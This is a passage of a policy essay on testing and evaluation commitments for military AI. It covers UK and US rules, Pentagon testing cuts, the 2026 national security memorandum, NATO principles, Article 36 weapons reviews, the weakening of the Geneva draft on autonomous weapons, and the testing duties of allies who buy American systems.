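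The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates the safety of British military aircraft, has acknowledged the limits of current methods. Engineers can write a detailed requirement for each small part of ordinary software and check the code against it. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so it has no comparable parts to check. The Authority warns that this difference may create safety risks that are "difficult to quantify", and says it cannot yet prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the system to contain the AI's mistakes. For example, a conventional program could stop an AI autopilot from making a turn that would damage the aircraft. Testers can check that program thoroughly, even if they cannot fully explain the autopilot.

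The directive has also proved difficult to carry out. Cockburn and Farrow (2026), in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, reviewed its requirements to identify practical problems in applying them. The UK Ministry of Defence published *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a progress report by its senior officers for responsible AI. Such a report is one way to keep the Declaration's promise to release "appropriate information", and Parliament can use it to question ministers.

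### American policy since 2025

The United States wrote most of the wording that the two international documents share, so changes in its practice matter more than changes in most other endorsing states. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts speed first. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the strategy's aim of an "AI-first" fighting force. Just Security notes that the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and that its only constraint on the technology is "any lawful use". This constraint cannot replace testing, because a use can be lawful in principle even if nobody has checked that the system does it well.

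In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth weakened one of the Pentagon's main checks by ordering the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The services can still test their own weapons, but the cuts leave less capacity for a second opinion from people who did not buy the weapons and have no stake in fielding them.

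President Trump ordered both more testing and faster adoption of AI in a memorandum dated 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced AI models available to their staff "without delay". It also requires the AI they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

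Two of the memorandum's provisions could lead to stricter testing than the international commitments require. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", whereas Measure I and NATO's reliability principle cover testing only within a system's defined uses. Under the American definition, testers of daylight recognition software would have a reason to test it at night, even if the army had no plans for night flights. The memorandum also bars companies from materially modifying a system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This clause is partly a response to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, but it also helps testers, who need to know when a supplier has changed a model.

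The memorandum set deadlines for two documents that would show how much of this the agencies had put into practice. The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and must then review it every year. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) described the update as still pending. In early December, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 directive, which refers to the Pentagon's AI principles, appears to remain in force.

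The second document was a set of standard TEVV methods for AI in national security. The Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit them to two White House officials. The methods would be published only "where appropriate", so the agencies could meet the deadline without outsiders seeing them. It is unclear whether the agencies have met the deadline. The memorandum also called for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

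Two former officials disagree in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* about how much the memorandum changes. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, emphasises that it moves testing inside the security agencies. Under President Biden, the government had relied on voluntary tests of advanced models through a civilian standards body and had pressed for shared international norms. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive, sees more continuity than change in the policy and says an update of the directive was already expected. He questions whether the administration will carry out what it has written. Both views are plausible. Security agencies can test a model on secret data and realistic missions, which a civilian body would struggle to do, but allies and the public will learn less from tests they cannot see.

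Congress may make some of the testing rules harder to drop. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law and set criteria for testing. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries", a phrase from the directive. In the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting most of that office's funding. The bill would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records would be valuable for testing throughout a system's life, because rare faults often appear only after far more use than trials can provide. According to NOTUS, the bill would also require the Pentagon to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. It had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported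 on it in June.

The armed forces are preparing to buy many more autonomous systems. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. It is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The deadlines she lists cover guidance to the forces, careers in robotics, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing. The command's armed drones would still have to meet the requirements of Directive 3000.09, in its present form or a new one.

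## Do voluntary testing commitments constrain anyone?

NATO's principles and the Political Declaration constrain a government about as much as its own national rules do. The United States and Britain have written testing into orders that their forces must obey, so their commitments have some practical effect. If a country without such orders fails to test, other governments can do little more than complain. Critics object that the commitments have no legal force, that their terms are vague, that no outside body checks the results, and that China and Russia have not joined. A treaty would address only some of these objections.

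### No legal force

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons make this objection most forcefully. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the UN talks in Geneva, Stop Killer Robots asked delegates to delete wording that treats legal reviews and testing as additions to states' legal obligations. It wants both to be legal obligations. Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the campaign, also wants a treaty. A commitment that carries no penalty for breaking it is least dependable in wartime, when a government has most reason to rush a weapon into use.

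A State Department spokesperson replied in 2023 that, with states so far apart, trying to negotiate a treaty "is likely to fail" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The spokesperson wanted states to clarify first how existing law restricts autonomous weapons. The timing supports this prediction. The Declaration went from an American draft to 46 endorsing states in nine months, while talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and have produced no treaty. But the United States opposed a treaty throughout, so it contributed to the failure it predicted. The Declaration also spread quickly partly because it required so little of the states that joined.

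A second defence is that the Declaration covers much more than a weapons treaty would. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from the group of government experts that ran the Geneva talks, applies to systems that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. It leaves out software that suggests targets to a person, which armed forces already use on a large scale. According to a Washington Post investigation summarised in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), American forces used a chatbot from Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. The Declaration's Measure I applies to that chatbot, but the Geneva draft would not if people decided on the strikes. This broader coverage is a real advantage, although the Declaration gives outsiders no way to learn whether anyone had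 tested the chatbot for choosing targets.

Defenders can also cite national rules that military officers must follow, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and Britain's directive on dependable AI. But the American directive is older than the Declaration, so it does not show that the Declaration changed anything. A case of a government writing its first testing rules because it had endorsed the Declaration would be better evidence, but no clear example has come to light.

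### The existing duty to review new weapons

The United States argues that existing law already does much of what campaigners want from a treaty, and stated in a 2024 submission to the UN that humanitarian law "already provides the applicable framework" for autonomous weapons. For testing, the most relevant rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

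Article 36 does not mention testing, but reviewers can hardly do without it. Suppose an army wants to put the vehicle-recognition software from the earlier example on a drone that attacks whatever the software marks. Humanitarian law prohibits weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military target. The army's lawyers therefore need test results to determine how often the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, in what surroundings, and whether commanders can confine the drone to places without buses.

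The duty is still narrower than measure I. A reviewer decides whether using the weapon would be lawful, and using an unreliable weapon may be lawful in an empty desert. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only advises a commander is a "means or method of warfare", and payroll software certainly isn't. Article 36 also doesn't specify how much a weapon must change before it counts as new. The Geneva draft is clearer and calls for states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon finds and attacks targets. No state has to publish a review, or even confirm that it carried one out.

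Article 36 of Additional Protocol I binds more than 170 states, including China and Russia, neither of which has endorsed the Declaration. It does not bind the United States, Türkiye, Israel, India or Pakistan, which have not joined the Protocol, although the United States has reviewed its new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. Only a minority of the Protocol's parties have disclosed that they have a regular review procedure, which suggests that even a binding duty can go largely unobserved when nobody checks compliance.

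### Terms that each state interprets for itself

Russia's complaint that "responsible" has no agreed meaning applies equally to "appropriate" testing in measure I. Steene and Jenks defend "appropriate" on the grounds that riskier systems need more rigorous testing, but two armies could still accept very different failure rates for the same weapon and both call their testing appropriate.

A treaty might not be more precise. Under the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, states "should" make sure they understand a weapon's capabilities and limits by testing it, "including realistic simulations" of its use. The draft specifies no failure rate or number of trials. It goes further in prohibiting the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack users cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. A government would struggle to show that it could anticipate those effects if it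 had not tested the weapon.

By July 2026 the draft had become more demanding. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed two of the draft's provisions. States were to test weapons in realistic and variable conditions, and to ensure that the functions that identify, select and attack targets were "adequately predictable and reliable". "Adequately" is nearly as open to interpretation as "appropriate", but the draft at least named two qualities that the tests should demonstrate.

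The United States and Russia had those qualities removed on the last day of the September session, according to the Post's investigation. Their delegations, with about ten lawyers each, spent some 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors. NV reports that they deleted the words "predictable" and "reliable", a clause on ethical considerations, and a requirement that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The group then adopted its report by consensus. The reported deletions do not include the testing provision. But without the two words, a testing provision would have the same weakness as measure I, because it would have states test their weapons without specifying what the tests had to show.

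Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch warned that the result would be "more civilian harm, less accountability" and riskier automated warfare. Neither the State Department nor Russia's foreign ministry answered the Post's questions about their reasons. The American position looks odd, since a Pentagon directive requires evidence that an autonomous weapon works as expected. One plausible explanation is that Washington accepts such a standard at home, where it can change the rules, but resists any international text that might later become law. Coyle's description of an American team "prepared to defend U.S. military autonomy" fits that explanation.

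### Results that outsiders cannot check

Russia's question about who judges a state's conduct also applies to test results. Each state judges its own results, and neither NATO's principles nor the Declaration requires it to publish them.

Governments have a good reason to keep some results secret. If an enemy learns that a recognition program fails when vehicles carry fresh branches, it will cover its vehicles with branches. Results kept from the public can still reach legislators, since Congress can demand information about American weapons and Parliament can question British ministers. But the danger of helping an enemy does not justify withholding everything, because a ministry could publish its testing method, the number of trials and the rank of the official who approved the system without revealing when the system fails.

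The Geneva draft would not require states to do even that. It encourages a "voluntary exchange of relevant practices" on legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial confidentiality. It is firmer about incidents that may have broken humanitarian law. States "must" have effective mechanisms to investigate and report them, but these mechanisms are internal, so an ally or a humanitarian organisation would have no right to see the results.

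Some treaties provide for outside checks. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit chemical plants. Inspecting software would be harder, because an army could install a new model the day after the inspectors left, and the old test results would no longer apply. Governments would have to agree on inspections or reporting as well as on making the commitments legally binding, and neither the Declaration nor the Geneva draft contains such an agreement.

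### Rivals outside the Declaration

Writing for the law and security site Lawfare, CNAS researcher Michael Depp defends the Declaration as a blueprint for a growing consensus but accepts much of the criticism that the main rival powers have not joined. He writes that talking only to governments that already agree "does little to change behavior" because it merely records an existing norm. He wanted the United States to recruit undecided states in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia.

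A treaty would have the same difficulty, since states can refuse to join it. Its supporters could write stronger rules if they gave up on consensus in Geneva and took it to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a text. But the United States and Russia could then stay out, and the rules would not bind two of the countries whose weapons the campaigners most want to restrict.

Depp's better argument is that countries working with American forces may refuse to operate alongside autonomous systems they consider unsafe. He singles out the Philippines, where the United States hopes to base such systems. Shared testing commitments, including NATO's, could reduce the risk of refusal whatever China and Russia do.

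That defence depends on allies meaning roughly the same thing by their promises. Oktenli (2026) argues in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that NATO has largely succeeded in making allied machines work together, but has not settled whose rules apply when two allies with different thresholds for permitting lethal action operate one system. He proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies put a shared system into service.

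One ally might accept a recognition program that misidentifies one vehicle in 100 in testing, while another allows only one mistake in 1,000. If their forces share data, the stricter ally's commanders may act on identifications from a program that fails their own standard. NATO's reliability principle gives the two allies shared terms for discussing the difference, but they will notice it only if they share their test results.

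### What happened after American policy changed

The change of administration in Washington in 2025 showed how easily a government can set aside a political commitment. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. The United States voted against it, though it had sponsored a resolution on the same subject the year before. In October, when the text was before the Assembly's disarmament committee, American diplomats had objected that it risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" and over American troops. According to Just Security, they also argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

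The resolution only arranged three days of informal discussion in Geneva in 2026. The American objection was about what might follow. That worry had some basis, because Just Security also wrote that the meeting could lead to a formal UN working group.

Two months after the vote, at the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present initially endorsed a closing text that includes testing. The United States and China were not among them. Sixty-three countries had endorsed the text of the previous summit, held in Seoul in 2024. The two totals are not fully comparable because governments could still add their names later, but the summits were clearly weaker without the support of the United States, which had taken an active part in the first two.

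The campaign for a treaty then also met a setback. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which hosts the Geneva talks, held a review conference in November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed that it open negotiations on binding rules. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported such rules, by the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026) reported that the United States preferred to spend five years developing non-binding guidelines.

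The conference decides by consensus, so any one state could block the proposal. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives a detailed account of how the wording changed on the final night, though his newsletter comes from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. According to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might see the glass as half empty.

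The United States can oppose a binding treaty without leaving the Declaration, as it did under President Biden while recruiting endorsing states. The Trump administration has not announced a withdrawal from the Declaration, and its vote against the UN resolution did not cancel the earlier endorsement. But it has stopped acting on the promises to keep talking to other endorsing states and to support wider efforts towards responsible use. The working groups stopped meeting, and the United States voted against a three-day discussion. It faced no legal penalty for either. The Pentagon's own testing rules have outlasted American diplomacy for the Declaration, which suggests that measure I depends more on those rules than on the international promise.

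### American systems in allied forces

These changes matter to European allies because they buy American systems. In a brief for the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026), Helena Eglit, Tomas Jermalavičius and Grete Põder argue that NATO's agreement on AI depended on American leadership. Europeans assumed that American policy would stay within the agreed principles and that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would keep complying with them. In their view, competition with China has since led Washington to drop many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. It now puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, while Europe cares more about adopting military AI safely, transparently and accountably.

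The evidence for this divergence is strong in diplomacy and in the tone of American policy. It is weaker on testing, because the 2023 directive apparently remains in force and President Trump's June memorandum calls for testing as well as speed. The cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office are better evidence for the argument.

The American case for speed is also serious. Commercial AI models improve within months, so a two-year testing programme may approve a model that is already out of date. If China fields better systems in the meantime, the delay could lead to American and allied deaths or make a war more likely. Even an imperfect tool may make fewer mistakes than the tired staff officers it assists. NATO and Britain also want to adopt AI quickly, and ICDS itself urges European allies to speed up the "coherent and safe deployment" of military AI.

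These are good reasons to test faster, with automated trials, ready-made test ranges and more testers, but not to test less, because a weapon that fails in combat endangers the soldiers who rely on it. An army also doesn't know that a tool makes fewer mistakes than its officers until it has compared them. A government that wants both speed and reliability would normally need more independent testers, but the Pentagon has cut their number.

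An ally that buys an American system has its own testing duties, whatever Washington does. NATO's reliability principle applies to the ally's uses of the system. If the ally is party to Additional Protocol I, acquiring a new weapon also triggers an Article 36 review. The Finnish army can learn little from American desert tests about how well a drone will recognise vehicles in a snowy forest. The change in American policy makes it riskier to accept the seller's assurances without checking them. Before signing a contract, the ally can ask for test records, information about the training data, advance notice of each new model, and the right to run its own trials.

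Large allies may be able to insist on such terms, but small ones have less bargaining power and fewer testers. NATO's planned test centres would help them, if the alliance finishes building the network. Eglit, Jermalavičius and Põder want Europe to develop its own military AI, including advanced models. These systems would need the same tests, but they would give allies an alternative when an American supplier refuses to open its records.
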